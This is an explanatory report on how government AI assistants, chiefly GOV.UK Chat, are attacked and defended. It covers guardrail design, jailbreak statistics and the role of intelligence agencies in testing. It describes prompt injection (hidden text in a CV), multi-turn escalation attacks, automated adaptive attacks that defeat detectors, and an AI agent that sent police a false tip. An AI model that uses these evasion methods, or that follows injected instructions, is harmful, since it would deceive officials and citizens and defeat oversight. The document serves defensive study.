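# Security of government AI assistants against state-linked attackers, and the role of intelligence agencies in testing them

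## Government AI assistants, their attackers and the agencies involved

A government AI assistant is a language-model system that a public body offers to the public or to its own staff. Some answer questions about tax or childcare, while others summarise papers, draft emails and write code for officials. They have spread quickly. In a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, 82% said that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. South Korea's intelligence service said in a briefing that more than 60% of the country's major public institutions had adopted AI by August 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea's spy agency convenes AI security officials from public institutions* (2025).

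Government AI assistants are targets for hostile states, like any other government computer system. Unlike older software, an assistant can often be manipulated with ordinary sentences, and its makers cannot list in advance everything it might write. Public bodies in several countries, including some intelligence agencies, now test assistants or the models inside them.

### Models, prompts and retrieval

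A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To answer a question, the program predicts one token at a time, adding each to the text before predicting the next.

The prompt is the text that goes into the model. Someone who types "How can I apply for free childcare?" sees only the question, but the prompt usually also includes the developer's instructions about tone and forbidden subjects, the conversation so far, and any documents the system has fetched.

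Fetching documents matters because a model on its own answers from patterns in its training data, which may be out of date or apply to another country. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches a chosen collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's public chatbot, answers from GOV.UK guidance, according to the official record by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which has since been abolished. Many assistants also have guardrails, checks outside the main answering step that block unsuitable questions or answers.

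### Three kinds of assistant

GOV.UK Chat is a public question-answering service. The Government Digital Service (GDS) officially launched it in the GOV.UK app in May 2026 as an alternative to searching 80,000 pages of guidance (GDS, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). Anyone with the app can question it. At launch it could do little more than find and explain published information, so a successful attacker would gain control of only some of the text it displayed.

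A staff assistant is used inside the organisation and can read what its users are allowed to read, such as case files, inboxes and draft policy. Researchers at the Center for Internet Security, whose work Help Net Security summarised, point out that these tools often have privileged access to systems and data. That access makes them useful to officials but also attracts thieves. The US federal government has a shared platform for such tools, called USAi. GSA, the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing, launched it so that other agencies could try out and adopt AI.

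An agent takes actions through software tools as well as writing text. The line between agents and staff assistants is blurred, since a product that drafts email replies becomes an agent once it can send them. Its mistakes then have direct effects. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

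### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 jailbreak attempts across two pilots. The person who sees the forbidden answer is normally the one who wrote the jailbreak, and an earlier government post, *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), used this point to reassure the public.

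Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains text, invisible to the recruiter, that tells the model to approve it for interview. The candidate does this without accessing the recruiter's system.

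David C is a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries that keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Training a model to give priority to the developer's text, or marking outside text as data, makes a successful injection less likely. David C doubts that anything will eliminate the risk, and advises designers to limit what the model can do if an injection succeeds.

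People in the field use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" loosely. Help Net Security, for example, counts attempts to override safeguards in direct conversation as "direct" prompt injection, which includes much of what others call jailbreaking. Defenders can usefully distinguish attacks by who wrote the hostile text. In a jailbreak the user wrote it, so an operator can watch, slow down or block that user. In an indirect injection the user is a bystander or the victim, and blocking the account would punish the wrong person.

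### What an attacker might want

A state-linked attacker is a group that a government runs, pays, directs or tolerates, or that researchers assess as serving its interests. The simplest goal such a group could have is to embarrass the government that owns the assistant. Assistants open to the public are the ones exposed to this, because anyone can question them and their answers appear under the government's name. A screenshot of one offensive answer is enough, and once it is circulating, it is hard to explain that ordinary users would almost never see such an answer.

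Misleading citizens is much harder. Someone who gets a chatbot to misstate the pension age in their own conversation doesn't change the answers other people receive. To do that, an attacker has to tamper with the guidance the system retrieves, the model, or the software around it. Faking a screenshot takes much less work and requires no attack on the system. Still, RUSI's *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* notes that Britain's 2025 National Security Strategy treats disinformation in general as a threat to social cohesion and public trust. Attackers could also use a staff assistant to mislead officials. A false summary would reach few readers, but one of them might be drafting advice to a minister.

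The staff assistant is the obvious target for an attacker who wants to steal information, because it can already open the files. A public service that draws on published pages holds little secret information beyond what people type into it. But people share a lot, even in public. In a comment under GDS's launch announcement, one person asked for help with a visa account and gave a name, though the passport and application numbers are blank in the published version. Users of GOV.UK Chat are told not to share personal details, and the service filters out those it detects.

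Disruption threatens agents most directly, because an agent that can delete records or send messages can do so on an attacker's behalf. David C's rule is to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct control of those tools. An owner may also take a service down because they no longer trust it. When Britain's Department for Work and Pensions detected an intrusion attempt in November 2026, it took a range of services offline as a precaution, though benefit payments continued and no evidence emerged that personal data had leaked (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Nothing public connects that attack with an AI assistant, but an operator who could not tell whether an assistant's answers were still sound would also have to switch it off.

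### What state backing adds, and why attribution is uncertain

Many of the people who try to jailbreak a public chatbot are presumably curious or bored and stop after an evening, but a state can pay people to continue. The work of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some idea of what paid experts can do. A New York Times reporter watched its attack team at work for an article carried by The Indian Express in May 2026. When a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, four experts used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. A foreign intelligence service could assign more people and keep them working for months.

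State-linked attackers can also use stolen logins. Staff assistants usually require a login, which keeps pranksters out but does much less to stop someone with a contractor's password. In March 2025, South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) warned that North Korean groups were reaching major institutions through their IT suppliers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korean Hacking Group Targets IT Service Firms*. The NIS said the groups' targets included the suppliers' emails and simple passwords.

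Attackers' patience is harder to document, but it suits indirect injection because a planted document can sit in an archive until an assistant retrieves it. Attackers can also benefit from choosing when to strike. Before South Korea's 2024 general election, NIS deputy director Baek Jong-wook warned of influence operations around the vote and of supply-chain attacks meant to cause social chaos. He named the North Korean official who he said had led earlier attacks, including the destruction of a bank's computer network (The Asia Business Daily, *NIS: "North Korea's 'General Election Manipulation' Concerns"*, 2023).

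Attribution is usually less certain. After attackers broke into systems at Britain's Foreign Office in October 2025, The Sun blamed Storm 1849, a group thought to operate from China. The trade minister, Chris Bryant, said it was "not clear" who was responsible and called some of the reporting speculation, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government confirms Foreign Office cyber attack* (2025). In the Work and Pensions case, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that the attackers had used AI tools, but the authorities had not yet identified them, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

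Public attribution is difficult because attackers route their traffic through other people's machines and borrow each other's tools, and a government that knows the culprit may keep quiet to protect its sources. It is also hard to prove that a state tolerates an attacker, since server logs don't record a foreign ministry's decision to ignore one. Attacks on assistants probably leave even less evidence. A jailbreak arrives as plain text from what looks like a normal account, and a hidden instruction may sit in a document whose author nobody can identify. A claim that a particular state attacked a particular assistant therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation log.

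### The agencies and their legal positions

Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency (ADS, *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches*, 2025). DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes it as the national technical authority for cyber security, including AI. AISI is a civilian body that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and belonged to DSIT. It took its present name in February 2025, with a remit centred on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT under the plan in *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI went to the Cabinet Office, and the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK Chat, Britain's best-known assistant, went to the culture department, so the assistant's tester and operator now answer to different ministers.

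AISI is a civilian body, but it has ties to the intelligence agencies. According to the Indian Express article, it has about 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director until August 2026, had been GCHQ's Chief AI Officer, according to his official biography, *Interim Director*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that he has since returned to GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser on technology, has taken over. The institute has no regulatory power and depends on companies for access to their models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, a story also covered in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

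The United States has a similar pair: the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. American media reported in spring 2026 that the NSA had obtained Mythos, an Anthropic model that is strong at finding software flaws, and was testing it, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an executive order that, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language without changing what the term covers.

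CAISSI's duties include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and checking foreign systems for backdoors, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that neither the federal government nor AI companies are legally required to act on its findings. CAISSI's independence within the Commerce Department has also become doubtful. Former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The president has also put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of his wider AI effort.

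South Korea gives much more of the work to its intelligence agency, the National Intelligence Service (NIS). A presidential decree governs the agency's cybersecurity functions, which include preventing attacks on state agencies, public institutions and schools, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The National Intelligence Service decree (2024) has articles on preventive measures, inspections, continuous monitoring and investigating incidents. The science ministry is responsible for the private sector and the defence ministry for the armed forces, according to The Asia Business Daily in May 2026. The NIS opened a National AI Security Center in February 2025, and it acts as secretariat for the working group on AI security that the presidential office announced.

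Since its 2024 amendment, the same decree also lets the NIS director track and neutralise attackers' bases abroad and in North Korea, as the Asan Institute notes. The NIS thus inspects ministries' defences and is also allowed to attack other people's systems, and what it learns in one job helps with the other. This also creates a conflict of interest, because an agency that finds a flaw in widely used software may prefer to keep it secret for its own operations. A civilian tester has less reason to do that, but will usually know less about what foreign services are planning.

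### Two tests that share a name

When one of these bodies "tests an AI", it may be doing either of two things, and news reports often run them together.

A test may aim to find out whether a deployed assistant resists attack. The testers try to make the whole system misbehave, with the same guardrails, documents and permissions it has in normal use. GDS says that it worked with AISI and other security experts in this way before releasing GOV.UK Chat. CAISI signed an agreement in March 2026 to support evaluation for USAi, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, although that evaluation may not include attacks. When testing agents, testers have to check every step as well as the result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that an agent can book a flight correctly and still make a serious mistake along the way.

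Alternatively, the body may be measuring whether a model could itself carry out attacks. AISI has models attempt a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, AISI reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had passed its most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes. The NCSC stressed that the tested models lacked the safeguards against cyberattacks that the public versions have. Leaving these out makes sense for measuring raw ability, but it means the result doesn't show how well the safeguards work.

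Neither result can substitute for the other. Suppose a ministry builds a chatbot on GPT-6.2 Astra that can only read published guidance and write replies in a text box. The chatbot can't use the model's skill at breaking into networks, but a determined user might still get it to write something offensive. A much weaker model with almost no hacking ability could leak a department's files if it has access to them and obeys an instruction in an email.

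Some work falls between the two. The anthrax exercise tested a model's refusals, which is relevant to jailbreaks, but the model had no access to a ministry's documents and none of its permissions. Studies of "uplift" measure how much a model helps a person do harm, and NIST has a draft guide to them out for comment until February 2027. These studies belong with the tests of attacking ability, although a person rather than the model carries out the attack.

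## How GOV.UK Chat works and what its pilots showed

GOV.UK Chat is unusually easy to examine from outside. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has published most of the code, several of the developers' design decisions and an official record of the system. The record dates from October 2025, so some details have probably changed, but readers can use these documents to follow one question through the system from start to finish. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "I have just had a baby, how can the government help me?"

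### Checks on the question

The public can use GOV.UK Chat only in the GOV.UK app, after signing in with GOV.UK One Login, the government's shared account system. According to the *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice, a code linked to that login groups each person's messages together. GDS can therefore see if the same account has tried to misuse the service 50 times. A state-linked attacker could get round this by registering many accounts.

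The software then checks the question against regular expressions, which are rules that describe text patterns. For example, a bank card number is 16 digits in a row, and an email address has characters on both sides of an @ sign. If the software finds a card number, email address or phone number, it rejects the question and tells the user. This limits what a thief could later steal from the logs, but it does not stop jailbreaks or catch personal information that has no fixed pattern. The parent could still type the baby's name and a diagnosis, and Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* notes that users can include their salary.

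A language model also checks whether the question is a jailbreak attempt. The developers' page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes this check as a separate call to the model, which returns "pass" or "fail". It can also look for attempts to make the system reveal its prompts. The check should stop well-known tricks before the answering step, but a carefully worded message may fool it because the checker is itself a language model reading the attacker's text.

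GDS keeps GOV.UK Chat's prompts private, although the rest of the code is public. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) gives two reasons. Jailbreak testing had shown that seeing the prompts would give a malicious person a significant advantage, and the prompts contain inflammatory examples of what the system must not write. Someone with the prompts could build a copy of GOV.UK Chat and practise on it without GDS seeing the failed attempts. Secrecy probably works better against hobbyists than against an intelligence service, which could try to steal the prompts from a developer's account.

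The system also sorts questions by what the user seems to want. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls this step question routing. A language model chooses from a fixed set of responses to greetings, requests for advice, questions that guidance can answer, and other types of message. The parent's question goes on to the search step. A user who asks who will win the World Cup gets a reply that the system can't answer, and a user who asks an ambiguous question gets a request for clarification.

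Routing prevents a lot of simple misuse, because the system doesn't write an original answer to a question it has classed as irrelevant or harmful. The obvious way around it is to disguise a hostile request as a question about tax or benefits. The official guidance *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the system uses earlier messages to interpret new ones, so an attacker can also spread the request over several harmless-looking messages.

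### Finding the guidance and writing the answer

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. GDS removes the types of document likely to contain personal data, along with material it considers unsuitable for a chatbot, leaving about 100,000. The software splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. A second kind of model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the parent's question, and the search returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A page about maternity allowance can therefore come up even if the parent didn't use those words. The software then moves more current and relevant types of document up the ranking.

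The filter makes it less likely that an answer will reveal someone's personal data. It works on whole documents and relies on their labels, so a name in an unexpected kind of document could still appear in an answer. Anyone could already read that document on GOV.UK, however.

Searching only GOV.UK also makes it much harder to plant false or hostile text. Anyone can put up a web page, but an attacker who wanted GOV.UK Chat to read a false rule about child benefit would have to get it published on GOV.UK, perhaps with an official's stolen login. According to *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024), the developers chose to connect the search index to GOV.UK's publishing feed so that edits would arrive almost instantly. The false rule would therefore reach the chatbot quickly, as would a correction once somebody noticed the problem.

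The answering model receives the question, the retrieved passages and GDS's instructions. In October 2025 this model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It ran in a GDS-controlled account on Amazon's cloud service, and Anthropic had no access to the questions. GDS instructs the model to use only GOV.UK guidance, to cite the pages it used, and to give a partial answer when the guidance doesn't cover everything. The parent should get a single reply that combines help from the tax authority, the Department for Work and Pensions and the Department for Education. The citation rules also reduce the risk that the model invents a link, which could harm users if it led to a fake benefits site.

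According to the official *GOV.UK Chat* record, the system instructs the model to ignore its training data. This instruction doesn't remove anything the model learned from the wider internet, and a user who gets the model to disregard GDS's instructions can bring that material out. A chatbot that retrieves only official guidance can therefore still write something offensive.

### Checks on the answer, and the logs

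The first version of the system GDS prepared for the public had no check on finished answers until red teaming exposed several problems. The developers didn't believe they could fix these by rewording the instructions, according to their decision record *Output guardrails* (2024). They considered checking each answer against every rule separately, which would have been more transparent but slower and more expensive. Partly because of the deadline for the first pilot, they instead used a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o that covered all the rules at once, and accepted the risk that such a complicated prompt might sometimes fail.

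The guardrail looks for personal data, advice on illegal activity, political rhetoric and other unwanted content. If an answer breaks the third and fourth rules, the guardrail returns "True" and the numbers 3 and 4, and the user doesn't get the answer. The guardrail is probably the most useful defence against embarrassment, because offensive words normally have to appear in the answer, where it can detect them without recognising the attacker's trick. An attacker could still try to disguise the words, or to make the answering model write text that misleads the guardrail.

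False statements in a polite official tone are harder to catch than offensive ones. At launch, the tax expert Dan Neidle asked GOV.UK Chat whether a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. It replied that the scheme had no upper income limit, according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, but parents lose eligibility above £100,000. The error occurred without an attack on the system, and the answer contained nothing offensive that a guardrail could detect.

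In 2024 the developers were willing to let some bad answers through because the pilot was closed to the general public and they were more worried that false alarms would make the service less useful. Now anyone with the app can use it, so a bad answer that gets through matters more. The developers' 2026 account describes a continuing tension between safety and natural conversation, but gives no figures for how often the guardrails miss bad answers or block good ones.

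GDS keeps questions, answers and the model's intermediate responses for 12 months. Automated monitoring flags possible safety problems for staff to review, and an administration system highlights malicious use. GDS can use these records to investigate an attack, block an account or improve a guardrail, but a screenshot of the chatbot's answer may be circulating by then.

A data thief would want GOV.UK Chat's logs most, because they contain whatever people typed. Clearing a conversation from a phone doesn't immediately delete the copy on the server. GDS makes theft harder by encrypting the database, restricting the administration system to its AI team and recording who uses it. A stolen staff login would still be dangerous, and changing the chatbot's prompts would not reduce that risk.

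### The benefits of a narrow design

GOV.UK Chat can't look up anyone's benefit claim or passport application, submit a form or change a record. It also doesn't search other websites, including those where departments run their own services. So even a successful jailbreak wouldn't expose a stranger's tax affairs or stop a pension payment.

These limits hold even when every guardrail fails. A guardrail has to detect a bad question or answer each time, and it will sometimes be wrong. GOV.UK Chat has no connection to benefit records, so however the model responds, an attacker who wanted those records would have to break into another system by ordinary means.

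GOV.UK Chat's limits make it less useful than many people would like. In the pilots, some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information. GDS wants to meet that demand, and several of its plans would remove the limits that now keep the damage from an attack small.

### Faster answers and planned actions

A planned change, answer streaming, would show users the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster replies. The output guardrail currently checks the whole answer before anyone sees it. With streaming, an offensive first sentence could appear before the check had finished, and a user could take a screenshot before it was deleted.

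GDS says that streaming answers would require it to redesign some of the guardrails, which it expects to be substantial work. The system could check each sentence before displaying it, but a sentence can look harmless until the next one changes its meaning. Holding back a few sentences at a time would give the checking model more context but lose some of the speed gained by streaming. Either method would probably need more calls to the checking model for each answer.

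Letting the assistant take actions would be a much bigger change. The Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes early work on simple transactions, handing users over to departments' support staff, and putting GOV.UK Chat inside departments' own services. GDS might also pass users to a department's AI agent. Diia.AI, a Ukrainian government assistant, inspired the work on transactions.

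The design team is experimenting with an agent that makes a plan, carries out a step, looks at the result and adjusts. Kowalczyk's *Actions, skills and modes* lists possible actions for someone buying a first car, including checking the vehicle's roadworthiness test and registering its new owner. For decisions such as retirement planning, the agent might switch to a more careful mode with extra verification. This work is still in test environments. An earlier government announcement, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, gave late 2027 as a possible start for a national service. Its examples included changing the address on a driving licence, registering with a doctor and registering to vote in the right constituency.

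An agent that could do these things would need personal information and permission to alter official records. Checking its final answer would no longer be enough, because the answer could look fine even if the agent had sent someone's driving licence to the wrong address. The system would have to check each action before carrying it out, and ask the user to confirm the important ones. If the agent also read messages from other services, it would take in text that GDS hadn't filtered, which would make prompt injection a much more serious threat.

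Kowalczyk's approach is to control the agent mainly by deciding which actions it can take, which keeps some of the present design's protection. An agent that can check a car's test date but can't change the car's owner will not transfer it to a thief, whatever an attacker persuades the agent to write. Each useful action that GDS adds will reduce that protection.

### The two pilots and the launch

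GDS ran the first large pilot on the web, where 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. It ran the second in the app in October 2025, when 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. The 508 jailbreak attempts made up about one in 52 of the 26,508 questions across both pilots. GDS reported that the guardrails stopped every attempt. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gave the same result for the October 2025 pilot.

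The pilots mainly tested whether people found the service useful and whether its answers were right. In a survey of app users, 73% found it useful. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurements to 90%, and the system answered 88% of the questions within its scope. GDS counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content, and many of the "inaccurate" answers were incomplete rather than false. Ordinary users are still far more likely to get a flawed answer than an offensive one.

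GDS made GOV.UK Chat available in the app on 26 March 2026 without advertising it. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. The app then had 563,000 registered users (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). If people attempted jailbreaks as often as in the pilots, those first 15,000 questions included nearly 300 attempts. The launch post doesn't give the number of jailbreak attempts, though GDS said performance had matched the recent pilot. In August GDS still described the service as experimental, and new users saw a warning that AI can make mistakes.

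AISI and the testers who carried out an IT Health Check, a security assessment, found GOV.UK Chat resilient overall, but both cautioned that nobody could guarantee that every jailbreak would fail. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, went further at the launch, saying the chatbot had been "tested to essentially destruction". Before the first pilot, GDS had disclosed in a *GOV.UK Chat* post on jailbreaking that internal testers had already got harmful or inappropriate output from the system. It later strengthened the guardrails.

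### What 508 failed attempts can show

The record of 508 blocked attempts is consistent with the warning that the next attempt might succeed.

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability *p* of success and that the attempts are independent. The probability that all 508 fail is then (1 − *p*)^508, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.59%. If the true success rate were higher than that, 508 failures in a row would have been quite surprising. A shortcut called the rule of three gives about the same limit. After *n* attempts with no success, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*, which is about 0.6% for 508 attempts.

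A success rate below 0.6% may still be too high for a service that hostile people can question thousands of times. The table gives the results for a few possible rates.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance of no success in 508 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 8% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 0.6% | almost 100% |

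If 0.1% of attack attempts succeeded, GDS would still see no successes in the pilots about 60% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 5,000 attempts would expect about five successes and would almost certainly get at least one.

Making 5,000 attempts isn't difficult for a state. At 10.7 seconds per answer, a single account could send them one after another in about 15 hours if nobody intervened. GDS might well notice and block the account, or change the guardrails partway through, but an attacker could respond by using many accounts and sending the questions slowly.

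The calculation also favours the defence by treating 508 as a complete count, when GDS could count only the attempts it detected. GDS doesn't explain in its published results how it identified them. If the team relied heavily on the jailbreak checker, the attempts most likely to be missing from the total are those that got past the checker. Staff read some conversations, but in the web pilot they manually scored only 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, about 4.5% of the questions asked. A single unnoticed success would change the result from 0 in 508 to 1 in 509, or about 0.2%, which is twice the rate that makes success almost certain in 5,000 attempts.

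The 508 attempts were probably not independent. If someone tries ten slightly different versions of a trick from the internet and they all fail, the ten failures provide little more information than one. If all 508 attempts provided only as much information as 100 independent ones, the upper limit would be about 3% instead of 0.6%.

Who makes the attempts matters even more. Pilot users had come to try a government service, whereas a determined state team would study the public code, work out which messages the guardrails blocked, and adapt its attacks accordingly. Its success rate could be far higher than the pilot users', and no statistical adjustment to the pilot results can show how much higher.

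The system also changed between the pilots. In another written answer, *Electronic Government*, Lloyd (2025) confirmed that earlier versions had used OpenAI's models, while the phase under way that October used Claude. The published total of 508 attempts isn't split by pilot. If attempts occurred at the same rate in both, only about 51 were in the app pilot, and 51 failed attempts would put the upper limit on the success rate at nearly 6% for the version closest to the one GDS launched. GDS also intends to keep upgrading the model, and each new version will start with no record of resisting such attempts.

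## Making an official assistant say something false or offensive

Someone who wants to discredit a government through its assistant can jailbreak the assistant and publish the answer, or change the documents the assistant reads so that it misleads people who ask honest questions. Changing the documents is harder because the changes are useful only if they keep affecting other people's answers, while a jailbreaker needs only one bad answer. The continuing effect also gives the owner more chances to notice.

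### Publishing a bad answer

A low attack success rate gives the owner little protection from ridicule, because the public sees only the successes.

The attacker may not need to jailbreak the assistant at all, since anyone can forge a screenshot or crop a genuine one. If a user gets an assistant to repeat an insult and then crops out the request, the insult looks like the government's own words. Guardrails cannot prevent forgery, so blocking jailbreaks cannot fully solve the problem.

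Blocking jailbreaks is still worthwhile, because a real failure does more damage than a forged one. If journalists can reproduce a real jailbreak, the government can't plausibly deny it. If the output is forged, the assistant's owner can search its logs and say that the assistant never wrote it. GDS keeps the logs needed to do this for GOV.UK Chat. Some people won't believe the denial, and publishing the log to convince them could expose what a user typed. Even so, a department that can check a screenshot within an hour is probably better protected than one that has halved its attack success rate but can't check what its assistant wrote.

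### Attacks spread over several messages

A multi-turn attack spreads a forbidden request over a conversation in which each message looks fairly harmless. Patil (2026) describes eight families of these attacks in *CivicShield*, a proposed defence for government chatbots. In one, the user starts with an innocent subject and escalates slowly, referring back to the model's replies. In another, the user splits the request into pieces and relies on the model to put them together. A user can also get the model to give a mildly improper answer and then treat it as a precedent for something worse.

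These methods work because the prompt includes the model's own earlier answers, so a conversation that has already drifted makes further drift more likely. A checker that processes only the latest message misses much of this drift.

Patil collects published success rates for such attacks, and most are above 90%. One method succeeded 94.8% of the time against GPT-4o. Many of the tested models are now old, and the rates don't show how well the attacks would work against a complete government assistant with its own guardrails.

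An output guardrail can still help prevent embarrassment, because even after a long conversation the offensive words usually have to appear together in one answer. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon, by contrast, can collect them in harmless-looking parts over several answers and assemble them afterwards.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks, which takes little effort to run and makes results easy to compare. But real attackers change their approach when it fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who did this. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero when first published. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

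Their automated attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed an attack, tried it, scored the result and used the score to write a better attack. In one version, a language model produced variations on the most promising attempts from each round. In another, reinforcement learning trained the attacking model itself by rewarding it for attacks that worked. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

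Some of the defences were extra instructions to the model. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so emphasising the user's request didn't help.

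Training the model on examples of attacks did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, rose from 2% on the fixed test to 96%. Of the 12 defences, the four separate detectors are the closest to GOV.UK Chat's guardrails. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages, and a detector strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many real messages.

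The MELON defence runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one. If the model still tries to take the same actions, the instruction for them probably came from the outside text. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about MELON, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

The researchers counted an attack as successful even if the attacker had refined it many times, so these percentages are not the chance that a single message gets through. The attacker also had plenty of computing power and sometimes feedback that a public service wouldn't provide, such as a detector's confidence score. An attacker using GOV.UK Chat would see only whether the answer came back, and GDS might block the account. Nasr and colleagues tested ten of the defences against prompt injection and only two against jailbreaks, though the attack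 success rates for those two were 98% and 100%.

The human results are harder to dismiss, because participants as a group succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated, despite having limited information and feedback. When the researchers compared the two methods on some of the scenarios, the group succeeded in all of them and the automated search in 69%. Counting group success is generous, since only one person has to succeed, but it is a suitable measure for a state that can employ a team and needs only one member to find something.

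Some defences have better results. Patil cites an attack success rate of 4.4% for Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic built around its models, which also withstood more than 3,000 hours of red teaming. TRYLOCK, which combines four measures at the level of the model, cut the rate from 46.5% to 5.6% in its developers' own evaluation. These are large improvements, but a rate of about 4% is still high for a service that has to avoid even one embarrassing answer, because 100 independent attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success. Real attempts may not be independent, however, since a good filter may stop every attack of a given type. The red-teaming result is therefore probably more informative than the percentage.

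Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. Such attackers probably make up most of the people who try to manipulate a public chatbot. Stopping them also makes it easier for staff to notice the few attempts that get further.

### The problem of false alarms

An owner who tightens the guardrails will block more innocent people. This is a serious problem for a government, because someone who can't get an answer about a benefit may have nowhere else to go. Patil gives the example of a person who asks about "controlled substances" to find out what their health benefits cover.

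Patil simulated four of the seven layers in the CivicShield design. These layers look for known attack phrases and compare the meaning of each message with sample sentences about hacking and about government services. They also keep a running risk score for the conversation and look for statistically unusual patterns. The simulation didn't include the layers in which several models check one another and staff review difficult cases.

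The test used 716 attacks or harmful requests and 720 harmless messages or conversations. The software detected 72.9% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 13.8% of the harmless items. When it was set to block only if there was more than one sign of trouble, the false-alarm rate fell to 2.9%, but it blocked only 29.3% of the attacks. The remaining detections would go to the two layers that Patil didn't simulate.

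A detection rate of 72.9% is less impressive for a service where attacks are rare. GOV.UK Chat's pilots received 26,508 questions, made up of 508 detected jailbreak attempts and 26,000 other questions. The table shows what would happen if CivicShield performed on these questions as it did in the simulation.

| | Flag anything suspicious | Block only with further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, out of 508 | about 370 | about 150 |
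| Harmless questions caught, out of 26,000 | about 3,590 | about 750 |
| Share of alarms that are real attacks | about 9% | about 16% |

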